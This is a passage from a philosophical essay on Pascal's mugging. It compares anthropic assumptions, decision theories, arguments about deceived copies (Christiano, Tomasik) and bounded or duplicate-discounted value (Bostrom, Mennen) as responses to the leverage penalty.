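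Olum anticipated this problem. He imagines a crank who believes that each planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks the theory is garbage, but the crank replies that the chance of them all being wrong is surely greater than 1 in 10^(10^100). Self-indication then multiplies the theory's odds by the number of copies, which makes the theory more likely than not.

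Olum uses an example to show that the trouble isn't unique to self-indication. A stranger asks for a dollar and promises ten dollars tomorrow. Someone who maximises expected value and would refuse no matter how much the stranger promised must think the chance of repayment falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The example combines Pascal's mugging with a proportional penalty, and it appeared seven years before Yudkowsky's post named the problem.

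Olum suggests that cosmology may need a similar rule, on which a theory loses prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. In the running example, such a rule brings the leverage penalty back exactly. If you divide each world's prior weight by its population and then multiply by its number of copies, the odds of honesty are

(10^-12 × m ÷ (m × 10^100)) ÷ (M ÷ (1,000 × M)) = 10^-109,

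as they were under self-sampling, and the ratio of gain to cost returns to 10^-6. The argument for the rule is weak, though. The story of the stranger shows what people who always refuse would have to believe, and they might simply be wrong to refuse.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković present the best-known objection to self-indication in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. They imagine that by 2100 physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the second. Everything else known to physics favours the two equally, and a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher announces that nobody need run the experiment, because the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion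 times more likely to be true.

Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of self-indication. Olum thinks the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable, but his rule about size allows him to deny that they do. Bostrom and Ćirković object that Occam's razor is a reason to avoid extra assumptions, not extra matter, and that cosmologists readily accept enormous or infinite universes. They also construct a second case to get around the rule. The universe is the same size under both rival theories, but under one of them observers are packed a trillion times more densely. A penalty on size affects both equally, so the philosopher is as confident as before. He bets on the dense universe and loses when the experiment favours the other theory. Since the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone, he still puts the odds at a million to one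 in his favour and bets again.

A mugger can exploit the same gap. If the world where the mugger is telling the truth packs its people so tightly that it takes up no more room than the world where the mugger is lying, a penalty on size leaves the ratio at 10^91 × m/M. A penalty on the number of people would close the gap. But then you would divide by population in the prior and multiply by it when you learn that you exist, which is self-sampling in two steps.

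Some philosophers accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion and argue that the story is unfair in having him lose. If the theories are equally likely and every population contains the same proportion of philosophers, then for each philosopher who loses this bet in the smaller universe, a trillion win it in the larger one. They also argue that the case is a scaled-up version of the coin machine. If two copies after tails justify a probability of 2/3, then a trillion copies justify near-certainty, and any cutoff in between would be arbitrary.

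They also point out that widely used theories have similar problems. Expected value theory is vulnerable to the original mugging. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing they contain, implies that a large enough number of barely worthwhile lives is better than any fixed number of excellent ones. We still think lives are worth saving even though somebody can name an absurd number of them, and on this view we should likewise keep self-indication even though somebody can name an absurd number of copies. This is a fair answer to the charge that self-indication is uniquely bad, but it helps less when you have to decide whether to pay, because the ratio contains the product of s and m, and the mugger can inflate both.

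If there is any positive chance that infinitely many people have your evidence, self-indication makes you certain that they do. You then can't use it to compare two infinite universes, since both have infinite weight. Self-indication can also fail when every world is finite. Armstrong notes that it fails whenever the expected number of observers is infinite, and that number is infinite under a complexity penalty, because the number of copies exceeds the penalty for infinitely many hypotheses. So 10^91 × m/M is correct for a choice between two worlds, but someone who considers every describable world gets no answer. Self-sampling also fails for infinite populations, because a share of an infinite population isn't well defined.

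### Counting the same copies twice

An evidentialist who uses self-indication lets the copies in twice. They raise the odds of honesty to 10^-12 × m/M, and then your payment takes credit for m × s lives while bearing the cost of M wasted payments. The ratio becomes

(10^-12 × m × m × s) ÷ (M × M × 10^-3) = 10^91 × (m/M)^2.

With a million copies in the honest world and one in the trick world, the causal reasoner's ratio is 10^97 and the evidentialist's is 10^103. The square can also make the evidentialist refuse when the causal reasoner would pay. The causal reasoner refuses only when M exceeds 10^91 times m, whereas the evidentialist refuses once M exceeds about 3 × 10^45 times m.

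A pair of bets devised by the philosopher Rachael Briggs shows what is wrong with this. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes the bets, which are given here in whole dollars. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She accepts because it is worth $1.50 on average. The scientists then put her to sleep and wake her once if the coin landed heads, or twice if it landed tails. If she is woken a second time, she does not remember the first. Each time she wakes, they offer her a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

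Self-indication puts tails at 2/3 when she wakes. As an evidentialist, she also reckons that after tails she takes the bet twice and wins $12. She therefore expects

2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19 = 5/3 dollars,

and accepts. But if the coin landed heads, she wins $17 and loses $19, and if it landed tails, she loses $14 and wins $12. She is $2 poorer either way. If she had counted the second waking only once, either by putting tails at 1/2 or by ignoring her other self's winnings, she would have turned the second bet down.

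*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends Beauty. If she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, when she wakes she has good evidence for tails and good reason to think that another waking self is choosing as she does, and the post argues that she has no principled reason to ignore either. It also argues that a belief about how a coin landed shouldn't depend on which decision theory you accept or how much you care about other people. That seems right about belief, but someone who expects to meet muggers would do well to settle on a policy beforehand, and such a policy counts each copy once.

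### Whether the penalty concerns belief or choice

*Pascal's Muggle* makes the leverage penalty part of the prior probability, which suggests that it is a fact about what to believe. Armstrong's work casts doubt on this. In his coupon example, evidential self-samplers and causal users of self-indication pay the same price, so their choices don't reveal how likely they think tails is. The match depends on who is in the self-sampler's pool, however, and in the mugging this makes a great difference:

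| How you locate yourself | You count only your own payment | You count every copy's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among everybody | 10^-6 | 10^-6 × m/M |
| Self-sampling among people who get the offer | 10^91 | 10^91 × m/M |
| Self-indication | 10^91 × m/M | 10^91 × (m/M)^2 |

The middle row leaves everyone without an offer out of the pool. Getting the offer is then no surprise in either world, so the odds of honesty stay at 10^-12. Counting every copy's payment in that row gives the same ratio as self-indication with only your own payment, which is Armstrong's equivalence. Dividing the credit equally among the copies would also give the figures in the first column, because each copy saves a separate googol of people. The leverage penalty appears only in the top row.

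Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. If the coin machine runs many times and everyone guesses tails, two-thirds of the guesses are right, but they are right on only half of the tosses. In his view, no further fact determines which way of counting is correct. His anthropic decision theory instead gives agents a rule for choosing. They look for a link between their decisions that will hold if they all believe in it, such as "we will all choose alike". They accept that link, then choose as an updateless agent would, using the prior and their own values.

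The link only has to hold if the agents believe in it, so the rule can cover people who aren't exact copies. Suppose each person in the coin example has a 50% chance of finding the coupon pretty and valuing it at an extra 5 pence. They can still count on making the same choice at prices below about 67 pence or above about 72 pence, but not in between.

The rule makes the presumptuous philosopher's bets depend on what he wants, and he doesn't have to announce the result of the experiment in advance. A selfish philosopher can win only one prize whichever universe he is in, so he bets at even odds. An altruist who adds up everyone's winnings will bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because many more philosophers collect if that bet wins.

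In the mugging, too, an updateless agent who cares about averages refuses at the same ratio, 10^-6, as a causal self-sampler who adds up lives. If choices are all that matter, the leverage penalty could equally well reflect a view about how the value of many lives adds up as a fact about how improbable the mugger's story is.

The closet example shows the limit of this approach. Whether a Graham's number of people are having your present experience seems to be a question about what exists, and you can wonder about it even when you have no decision to make. Armstrong's rule determines how to bet on the answer once you have specified what you value, but it doesn't help someone who is only curious about the answer.

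### What a defender of the penalty has to accept

Anyone who wants the penalty to be a matter of belief has to reject self-indication, and the presumptuous philosopher and the closet are good reasons to do so. But rejecting it isn't enough, because self-sampling within a narrow pool also removes the penalty. Bostrom and Ćirković reject self-indication and still avoid the doomsday argument by letting the pool of possible selves change with what you know. A defender of the penalty can't easily do the same, because if the pool may shrink until your early place in history is no surprise, it may also shrink until getting the mugger's offer is no surprise.

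The defender must therefore accept a wide pool and the strange inferences that follow from it. Olum takes one of these from Bostrom. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a nearby star has exploded, but the light hasn't reached us yet. We firmly resolve that if it has exploded, we will colonise space and increase the number of people who ever live a thousandfold. Self-sampling then turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the explosion into odds of 9 to 1,000, because we would be unusually early people if it had happened. Our plan seems to have made the star safe. A penalty of 10^-100 on the mugger's offer relies on the same kind of inference, with far larger numbers.

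Someone who finds that unacceptable can keep self-indication and get the limit from another source. One option is a prior that gives lower probability to larger populations, but this requires a strong assumption about the universe before observing it. The remaining option is a ceiling on value, which would stop the mugger from gaining by adding either copies or lives.

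## The case that deceived copies raise the cost of paying

An updateless agent and a causal user of self-indication both arrive at a ratio of 10^91 × m/M. If there is one deceived copy for every copy who gets an honest offer, this ratio is an overwhelming reason to pay. But M is the number of copies whose payments go to a fraud, and so far nothing has connected it to the size of the mugger's promise. Anyone who takes seriously a world where a googol of people wait for a mugger to save them should also take seriously a world with a googol of people and no honest mugger. A great many copies of you could live in that second world, and if they all pay, the waste is enormous too.

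### Everyday choices with enormous stakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this kind of argument in the comments on his forum post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, which proves that preferences with no upper limit conflict with some weak-looking principles of choice. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had suggested a leverage penalty as a possible way out. Christiano replied that if a "pivotal" decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there can equally well be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations, each making a separate decision correlated with all the others. If you are one of them and have a sandwich for lunch, 3↑↑↑3 people have a sandwich for lunch. The stakes of everything are then about as large as those of the pivotal decision.

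The same goes for five dollars, which saves about a thousandth of a life when given to GiveWell's recommended charities. If a googol of copies each have five dollars to spare and a charity to give it to, together they can save 10^97 lives. So a mugger who offers a single copy 10^97 lives is offering no more than all the copies could save through ordinary donations.

This argument assumes either that you count your copies' actions along with your own, as an evidentialist or an updateless agent does, or that you use self-indication, which has the same effect here.

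### People who wrongly believe they are pivotal

Christiano's argument also covers people who wrongly think they hold the pivotal position. He sees no special difficulty in coming to believe that 3↑↑↑3 potential people depend on a few events, since the same reasoning leads some people to believe this about 10^100 future people. But in a world of that size, he thinks it plausible that roughly 3↑↑↑3 "dreamers" will inevitably believe by mistake that they are taking part in such an event, either because no such event exists or because it exists and they have no part in it.

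The dreamers make sacrifices that achieve nothing. Their number grows with the population, so their total sacrifice does too, and it stays comparable to what is at stake in the pivotal event. Christiano accepts that the chance of really being pivotal can still dominate your decision in some cases, but only when you have normal evidence that you are pivotal. He holds that large stakes can't replace that evidence.

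When the payment is as small as the mugger's, the dreamers in the honest world don't justify refusing by themselves, so the case for refusing has to rest on trick worlds, where people pay and nobody gains. Suppose the honest world contains one genuine offer, and one in 1,000 of the googol people waiting for rescue gets a fraudulent one. If everybody pays, 10^97 dreamers each waste a thousandth of a life, for a total of 10^94 lives. The one genuine payment saves 10^100 lives, a million times as many. Even if every person in that world got a fraudulent offer, the waste would be only 10^97 lives. However many lives the mugger promises to save, the waste is never more than a thousandth of that number.

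### The running example with equal populations

Suppose the trick world has the same population as the honest one, about m × s people. One in 1,000 of them gets the offer, so

M = r × m × s = 10^-3 × m × 10^100 = 10^97 × m.

For an updateless agent, the ratio becomes

10^91 × m ÷ (10^97 × m) = 10^-6,

and you should refuse. With one copy in the honest world, paying has an expected gain of 10^-12 × 10^100 = 10^88 lives. In the trick world, 10^97 copies each waste a thousandth of a life, which costs 10^94.

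A causal reasoner who uses self-sampling gets the same result. If N is the number of people at stake, the expected gain from the policy of paying is 10^-12 × N and the expected cost is 10^-3 × N × 10^-3, so N cancels. Self-sampling divides the gain by the size of the honest world and keeps the cost fixed, whereas the updateless agent multiplies the cost by the size of the trick world. The two methods give the same ratio of gain to cost when the worlds are equally large.

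Matching the populations also changes the result for evidentialists:

| How you reason | M = m | Equal populations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, causal | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| Self-sampling, evidential | 10^-6 | 10^-103 |
| Self-indication, causal | 10^91 | 10^-6 |
| Self-indication, evidential | 10^91 | 10^-103 |
| Updateless, every life counts in full | 10^91 | 10^-6 |

Self-sampling and self-indication agree whenever the two populations are equal, as in the last column. The evidentialists refuse far more firmly than they need to because they count the deceived copies twice, once in the odds that the mugger is honest and once in the cost of paying.

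Once N cancels, the ratio depends only on the prior weight of the honest world, the cost of a payment and how common fraudulent offers are, so the mugger can improve the offer only by doing something that frauds rarely do. Suppose the mugger puts on a display that only one deceived person in a billion sees. The other copies who see it choose as you do, but in the trick world they are only a billionth of the deceived copies. The ratio therefore rises from 10^-6 to 1,000, and you should pay. A causal self-sampler reaches the same ratio after evidence of a billion to one.

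### Keeping five dollars in many branches

A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* had earlier tried to multiply the cost of paying by appealing to quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe keeps branching. Within a second of your paying, small differences in how your head gives off heat would produce a vast number of slightly different versions of you, all five dollars poorer. The commenter guessed that this number was closer to 3↑↑↑3 or a googolplex than to the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3, but hoped that another argument could close the gap.

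Others objected that the people the mugger threatens would branch too, which multiplies the cost of paying and the threatened harm by the same number. The commenter answered that people simulated on an ordinary computer wouldn't branch, because the computer runs the program the same way each time. But the mugger might have physical people hidden somewhere, and even a tiny chance of that would matter at these stakes. It also isn't clear that branching multiplies anything. If each branch gets only a share of a fixed amount of reality, the total loss across all branches is still five dollars.

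The most damaging reply was that a counter-argument has to scale with the number of people threatened, and this one doesn't. In the running example with one copy in each world, suppose you branch into 10^91 versions and nobody else branches. The ratio then falls from 10^91 to 1. If the mugger promises 10^200 lives instead of 10^100, it rises again to 10^100. The number of branches depends on the physics of your surroundings, not on what the mugger says. In Christiano's argument, the extra payers are separate people in a large world, and their number rises with the number of people the mugger claims to be able to save.

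### Simulated copies and the far future

Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) gives a reason to expect more deceived copies as the number of people at stake grows. A universe with enough computing power for one genuine Matrix Lord also has room for many impostors, who might make the offer for amusement or to test their software. It also has room for an astronomical number of people who hallucinate or dream the offer. If these cases grow in proportion to N, your chance of being able to help N people is about k/N for some constant k. The expected number of people you help is then about k, however large N is.

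Tomasik counts exact copies of you, so he does not have to decide who belongs in the pool of people you might have been. If a mugger stipulates that none of the people awaiting rescue will ever meet a mugger, Tomasik answers that plenty of your copies elsewhere in the multiverse will still meet fake muggers.

Tomasik mainly targets the view, held by some altruists, that shaping the far future is perhaps 10^30 times as important as helping the people and animals alive now, because the future could contain so many more minds. If we live on the original Earth, our actions may affect all of those minds. But advanced civilisations may simulate planets like ours, and he expects most of the simulations to be short. A copy of you in a short simulation has no far future to influence, though it can still help the simulated beings around it.

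Imagine one real Earth and three simulated ones, with a copy of you on each. A self-sampler gives a probability of 1/4 to being on the real Earth, so work on the far future has one chance in four of mattering, while short-term help works wherever you are. Someone who acts for all four copies reckons that long-term work succeeds once and short-term help succeeds four times. Both ways of counting reduce the relative value of long-term work to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Tomasik shows that they agree in general, much as the causal self-sampler and the updateless agent do when the honest and trick worlds have equal populations. Under some simplifying assumptions, his formula for the value of long-term work divided by the value of short-term help is

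T × D ÷ (E/N + F).

N is now the amount of conscious experience that future computers will support, and E is the amount on Earth over the next century or two. T measures how much more intense and controllable future experience will be, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing it from here. F is the fraction of future experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to colonise space. As N grows, E/N approaches zero, but the result cannot exceed T × D ÷ F.

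Tomasik's rough guesses are 10^4 for T, 10^-3 for D and 10^-6 for F, which give a ratio of 10^7. If there were no such simulations and E/N were 10^-30, the ratio would be 10^31. On these figures, which he presents as little more than illustrations, the simulated copies remove most of the far future's advantage but still leave it ten million times as important as the short term.

You don't have to be confident that simulations are common. If there is only a 1% chance that F is as large as 10^-6, the ratio rises to about 10^9, which is still far below 10^31. Someone might object that you have some chance of being on the real Earth, and that only there could your work have an astronomical effect. Tomasik points out that this treats you as a single copy. If your decision settles what all your copies do, short-term help also has astronomical effects, since every copy provides it.

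Both arguments tie the number of mistaken people to the size of the stakes, but Tomasik's depends on simulators. The computers that would hold the future minds also run the simulations, so if F is fixed, more future minds mean more deceived copies. Christiano's argument requires only a large population in which many people make ordinary choices or misjudge their own importance. Like the dreamers in the honest world, Tomasik's copies share a reality with the people who really are pivotal. Such copies limit the expected gain to a constant, which can still be large enough to favour the pivotal act, as it is in Tomasik's estimate. The equal-population calculation reaches a ratio below 1 because it adds trick worlds that contain no pivotal act.

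### How probable and how large the trick worlds must be

The equal-population result gives the large trick world a prior weight of 1, which is generous. Suppose that weight belongs to trick worlds of modest size, and that one as populous as the honest world has a weight of only w. The modest worlds contribute almost nothing to the cost, because so few people in them can waste their money. The ratio is then about

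(10^-12 × N) ÷ (w × 10^-6 × N) = 10^-6 ÷ w.

Refusing is correct only if w is above 10^-6, so the large trick world's prior probability must be more than a million times the honest world's. The trick world could also be smaller than the honest one, as long as its weight multiplied by its population is more than a million times the same product for the honest world.

A complexity penalty somewhat supports this. The honest world and a large trick world have the same enormous population, but a description of the honest world must also include the mugger's powers and willingness to use them as promised, while a description of the trick world must add only some ordinary liars. If leaving out the powers and the willingness saves more than 20 bits, the trick world passes the test.

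But perhaps only a Matrix Lord could create such a population. The alternative to an honest Lord would then be a dishonest one, which takes about as many bits to describe. With w at 10^-12, the ratio is a million and you should pay. Christiano's argument therefore works only if huge populations are possible in universes without magic. That doesn't seem far-fetched, since several leading theories in cosmology imply an infinite universe, but infinite populations create a separate problem.

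The mugger can also name a number larger than any you have thought about. Suppose you have considered trick worlds with up to 10^200 people, so M is at most 10^197, and the mugger promises one copy 10^300 lives. The expected gain is 10^288 lives and the expected loss is 10^194, so the gain is 10^94 times the loss. You can restore the balance by adding a trick world with 10^300 people, but the mugger can then raise the offer again.

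An agent whose prior already covers every describable world doesn't have this problem. Any short program that computes the mugger's number can also set the population of a trick world, so the prior already includes a matching trick world. A person can't list all those worlds in advance, so they would have to add the matching one after hearing the offer. That seems reasonable for a limited reasoner, as long as it is clear that the mugger's number prompted the addition. Otherwise, the person would seem to be making up costs to avoid paying.

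### Stakes that involve no deciders

The cancellation also requires that whatever is at stake can make choices, or at least comes with people who can. In the earlier variant, each honest payment saves a googol of animals, and the honest world has 1,000 people per offer. A trick world with the same numbers of people and animals has only m people whom a fraud could deceive. If M equals m, the updateless agent's ratio is back at 10^91, even though the two worlds are the same size.

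Christiano noticed this dependence. He says the argument involves some necessary relationship between moral value and agency, which he finds not obvious but at least plausible. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, a set of notes on the same problem, describes a similar gap in a leverage penalty based on self-sampling. If beings that make no choices can matter morally, someone can construct hypotheses with a vast number of them and very few agents. The notes suggest this could be an argument that moral worth requires agency. It would be a poor argument, because a chicken's inability to be the target of a Pascal's mugging has no bearing on whether it can suffer.

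Tomasik also considers the possibility that fundamental physics itself involves some kind of suffering. If a future civilisation could permanently change the laws that produce it, the stakes might exceed the combined stakes of all minds on computers. More suffering of this kind wouldn't bring more simulated copies of you, so no number of good deeds repeated across simulations could match it. In a related case, civilisations have so much computing power that they run every simulation of interest with a tiny fraction of it. F would then shrink as N grew, and his limit would rise without end. Tomasik replies that a few civilisations would probably value such simulations for their own sake, which might keep F above 10^-15 or 10^-20. At 10^-20, his formula allows long-term work to be up to 10^21 times as important as short-term help, a limit so high that it would have little practical effect.

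### Whether this is a leverage penalty

Soares accepted the point about sandwiches but disagreed with Christiano about whether a leverage penalty was still needed. He distinguished "cosmically large" numbers such as 10^100 from "mathematically large" ones such as 3↑↑↑3, and asked how anyone would learn that 3↑↑↑3 happy people depended on their choice. Christiano asked how we would learn this about 10^100 future people, and why the same process wouldn't work for 3↑↑↑3.

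Soares agreed that it would. He advised against worrying about the 3↑↑↑3 people until you have the sort of reasons for thinking they depend on you that we now have for thinking 10^50 people do. Christiano replied that this doesn't seem consistent with anything like a leverage penalty. Christiano is right if the penalty is a prior probability of one in 3↑↑↑3, because no evidence could then give you such reasons.

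Soares then said that he wasn't especially enthusiastic about penalties added by hand, and that he had probably been using the term more broadly, to mean any feature of good reasoning that keeps enormous gambles from dominating decisions. He guessed, for example, that an agent that properly treats itself as part of the world might find such gambles much less probable than their short descriptions suggest, but he said he didn't know how to make a leverage penalty work.

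Another of Christiano's objections applies to the broad version. Even if enormous outcomes are improbable, he argued, you can still ask which of them you would prefer in a thought experiment. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is still inconsistent after learning that B will never happen. Soares didn't see how this counted against him, because he was questioning whether you can combine infinitely many gambles into one and had no objection to considering each separately.

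Christiano's argument could count as a leverage penalty in Soares's broad sense, because it stops the mugger from gaining by naming a larger number. In the narrow sense, it replaces the leverage penalty. A causal self-sampler who hears the offer lowers the odds that the mugger is honest from 10^-12 to 10^-109. Christiano's argument leaves the honest world's weight at 10^-12 and instead raises the cost of paying by the same factor of 10^97.

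This matters in the story of the physicist whose equations imply a googolplex descendants. The leverage penalty requires you to reject the equations, whereas Christiano's argument lets you believe them and then consider how many people with your evidence would be wrong to think that the future depends on them. The two approaches also give different results when no large trick world is probable enough. The self-sampler still refuses at a ratio of 10^-6, while the updateless agent's ratio can reach 10^91. Christiano describes his assumptions as much weaker than a strong leverage penalty. That is fair for beliefs about physics, but his argument also needs assumptions about large trick worlds that the penalty doesn't.

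### When the totals have no limit

With only two worlds to compare, equal populations settle the matter. An agent that considers worlds of every size has to add up the gains and costs across all of them, and the total may not settle on any value. Suppose there is an honest world and a trick world with 10^100 people each, another pair with 10^200 people each, and so on, with the same prior weights in every pair. Adding them one at a time gives:

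| Worlds counted so far | Expected result of paying, in lives |
|---|---|
| Both worlds with 10^100 people | about −10^94 |
| The honest world with 10^200 people as well | about +10^188 |
| The trick world with 10^200 people as well | about −10^194 |

The total keeps switching between a huge loss and a huge gain. The prior weights must fall from one pair to the next to add up to 1, but the switching continues even if each pair is a million times less probable than the one before. You refuse the mugger if you always finish a pair before stopping, but you pay if you always stop after the next honest world.

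*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* shows that a similar problem arises under Solomonoff induction without a mugger. For any number m, there is a program that lists everything you have observed so far, then simulates one long, happy human life m↑↑↑m times. It fits all your evidence because the evidence is written into it. Its length is a large constant C plus about log m bits to specify m, so its prior probability is about 2^-C ÷ m. The expected number of happy lives it contributes is 2^-C × (m↑↑↑m) ÷ m. This grows so fast with m that the sum over every m is infinite, whatever you decide to do.

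Christiano thinks our actual situation is like this, at least for quantities such as the expected number of happy people. He compares it to the St Petersburg lottery, a game that pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds one dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Soares, who had hoped to rule out such gambles, said this shifted his view a little.

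Neither the probabilities nor the values require us to pair each honest world with a trick world of the same size, though doing so is a natural way to organise the sum. Christiano says that it still matters how much more we care about bigger universes, and he doesn't claim that counting the dreamers solves this part of the problem.

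## The case for limiting how much value copies add

Nearly every calculation so far rests on the assumption that saving N people is N times as good as saving one. If that is wrong, you can give the mugger's story the same probability an ordinary sceptic would and still have good reason to refuse. Christiano doubts that a universe of size 10^30 matters 10^10 times as much as an equally simple one of size 10^20, and thinks the factor might be two or even less. Others would discount only people who are exact duplicates of one another.

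### More people than possible minds

If there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons have to share. *3^^^3 holes and <10^(3×10^31) pigeons (or vice versa)*, a post on LessWrong, applies this principle to the mugger's beneficiaries. Suppose a being has 10^30 parts, which is more than the number of atoms in a human body, and each part can be in 10^30 states. The number of possible states of the whole being is

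(10^30)^(10^30) = 10^(3 × 10^31).

The number of possible distinct people is tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3, and even compared with a googolplex. Among 3↑↑↑3 people, nearly everyone would therefore be identical to a vast number of others and have exactly the same experiences.

If duplicates add no value, the mugger can offer at most one life for each possible mind. That limit is far too high to justify refusing. In the running example with one copy in each world and no leverage penalty, you should refuse only if the rescue is worth less than 10^9 lives, and the googol people to be rescued could easily all be different.

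The mugger can also promise larger minds. One participant in the debate over the leverage penalty pointed out that a short description is enough to specify minds of size 3↑↑↑3. The minds can be smaller than that and still all be different. A mind with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states, so if 3↑↑↑3 is written as a tower of 3s, that many different minds each need a number of bits roughly equal to a tower one level shorter.

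Another reply is that people who start out identical may diverge. A commenter on the pigeonhole post gave little extra weight to copies that never diverge, but thought copies matter separately if they have different surroundings and therefore different futures. This is of limited help to the mugger if the lives are of human length, because even if someone passes through 10^20 successive states in a lifetime, there are only 10^(3 × 10^51) possible lives, far fewer than a googolplex.

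In *How many thoughts are there?*, Porpora disputes Tegmark's claim that an infinite universe must contain your exact duplicate within about 10^(10^115) metres. The claim assumes that everything about a person depends on a finite number of possible arrangements of quantum states. Porpora challenges this assumption, arguing that the claim fails if the possible thoughts, persons and life histories are infinite in number. If he is right, a large population need not contain duplicates, though it still might.

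### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. According to the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel the same. According to Unification, there is one experience, and the second brain is a redundant basis for it. The only explicit opinion he found in the literature was from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification. Zuboff (1990) describes a conversation about infinitely many identical conversations elsewhere, which seemed possible because a conversation has only finitely many discernible variations.

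Unification has some consequences that are hard to accept. If a brain is in severe pain, making an exact copy of it adds no pain, so a hedonist would not object to it. In an infinite universe where chance produces every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could ever add any pain or pleasure. Your brain might begin producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain ever has, and stop two minutes later.

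Bostrom also objects that counting identical experiences only once would weaken the evidence we get from measurements. Cosmologists measure the temperature of the universe's background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. We can still trust our measurement because the mistaken observers are relatively rare. But if identical experiences count only once, we can no longer rely on that rarity, and the measurement doesn't tell us much about the temperature. Self-sampling and self-indication would likewise be unable to count m copies with your evidence separately, because those copies would amount to a single experience.

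Duplication avoids these problems but needs a way to count minds. The pigeonhole post describes a computer in which every chip has a mirror-image twin on top of it, separated by a thin insulating layer. Two computers running the same mind in separate boxes might count as two minds, but removing the insulation between the doubled chips leaves one computer with thicker wires. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* raises a related problem for functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system's parts work. If each part of one mind is paired with the matching part of its duplicate, the pairs seem to make up a third mind.

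Bostrom thinks the insulation determines whether there is one experience or two. Before it is added, current blocked in one half of a wire would flow through the other half. Afterwards, each half could process a different input independently, even if they never receive different inputs. He argues that with unreliable components there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. The formulas for the mugging could still apply, since m and M don't have to be whole numbers.

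### Discounting copies on both sides

Someone who counts duplicates only once must apply the same rule to the people the mugger saves and to the people who lose by the payments. Suppose the copies' surroundings are duplicates too, so that each deceived copy's five dollars would otherwise have helped an identical stranger. The M wasted payments then count as one. For an updateless agent, the ratio of gain to cost becomes:

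| How duplicates count | M = m | Equal populations |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts in full | 10^91 | 10^-6 |
| Duplicates count once, and the googol people behind each offer all differ | 10^91 | 10^91 |
| Duplicates count once, and everyone the mugger saves is identical | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |

In the last row, the mugger's offer counts as saving only one life, so you should refuse. In the middle row, the discount makes things worse because the argument from correlated stakes relied on 10^97 deceived copies for every honest offer. Those copies now count as one, while the googol beneficiaries still count separately.

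Counting the M wasted payments in full would lower the middle row's equal-population ratio to 10^-6 ÷ m. This is legitimate if the deceived copies live in different places and their donations would help different people, but arbitrary if the two groups of duplicates differ only in whether they help or hurt the mugger's case.

Under a milder discount, each new copy adds some value, but less than the one before. If n identical people are worth the square root of n lives, a googol of them are worth 10^50 lives, and the ratio is still 10^41. If they are worth the base-10 logarithm of n lives, a googol are worth only 100 lives, and the ratio falls to 10^-7. But the mugger can then promise a googolplex of identical people, which brings the offer back to 10^100 lives, so diminishing value protects you only if the total also has an upper limit.

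### Mennen's case against linear value

In 2017 Alex Mennen criticised the assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of people, even if some are duplicates. Mennen called this the Linear Utility Hypothesis, where "utility" is the measure of value whose expected amount an agent maximises. It holds that the value of someone's experiences doesn't depend on what else exists, so n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one.

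Mennen asks you to choose between a guaranteed future of 10^100 long and happy lives, and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10^102 such lives and a 90% chance of immediate human extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would call taking it crazy. None of the probabilities is tiny, so the usual reasons for distrusting a mugger don't apply.

Some commenters doubted this intuition. One, who tentatively favoured the gamble, suggested that people treat 10^100 and 10^102 as if they were 100 and 102. Another compared it to feeling much the same about saving 1,000 lives and saving 10,000, which people ought not to do on reflection. Mennen replied that both of those numbers are small compared with everybody who exists, so a smooth measure of value will be nearly proportional to the number of lives over that range. That reasoning doesn't extend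 to choices that determine almost everything of value.

One example suggests that the value of experiences doesn't add up even within a single life. You could live n more ordinary years, or live through next year and then repeat it n times, losing your memory of it each time. Mennen expects nearly everyone to prefer the ordinary years, even if next year will be better than average. This shows that people value variety and continuity, but it doesn't show that the value of separate lives has a limit.

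The argument for a limit comes from the mugging itself. If your utility is unbounded, then for any probability above zero, some reward is large enough to justify giving up five dollars for that chance of getting it. So someone who would refuse at a fixed probability, whatever the reward, doesn't have unbounded utility. Mennen regards this as close to a definition. This reasoning assumes that the person maximises expected utility, but they might instead refuse because they ignore very small probabilities.

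### Mennen's objections to the leverage penalty

Mennen doubts that the leverage penalty is anyone's real reason for refusing the mugger. Suppose that after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if the story about 3↑↑↑3 lives is true, then so is some unrelated and unlikely claim. If you later got a chance to bet on that claim at attractive odds, you would probably think the mugger's remark was relevant. But if you gave the mugger's story a probability near 1 in 3↑↑↑3, the remark should make no difference to an ordinary bet.

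The other objection is that you should choose a policy, as an updateless agent does, and that this removes the leverage penalty. In Mennen's example, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and one meets a Matrix Lord who will kill all the others unless that copy pays. When commenters pointed out that a world of the same size could contain very many frauds, Mennen agreed and wrote a follow-up, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*.

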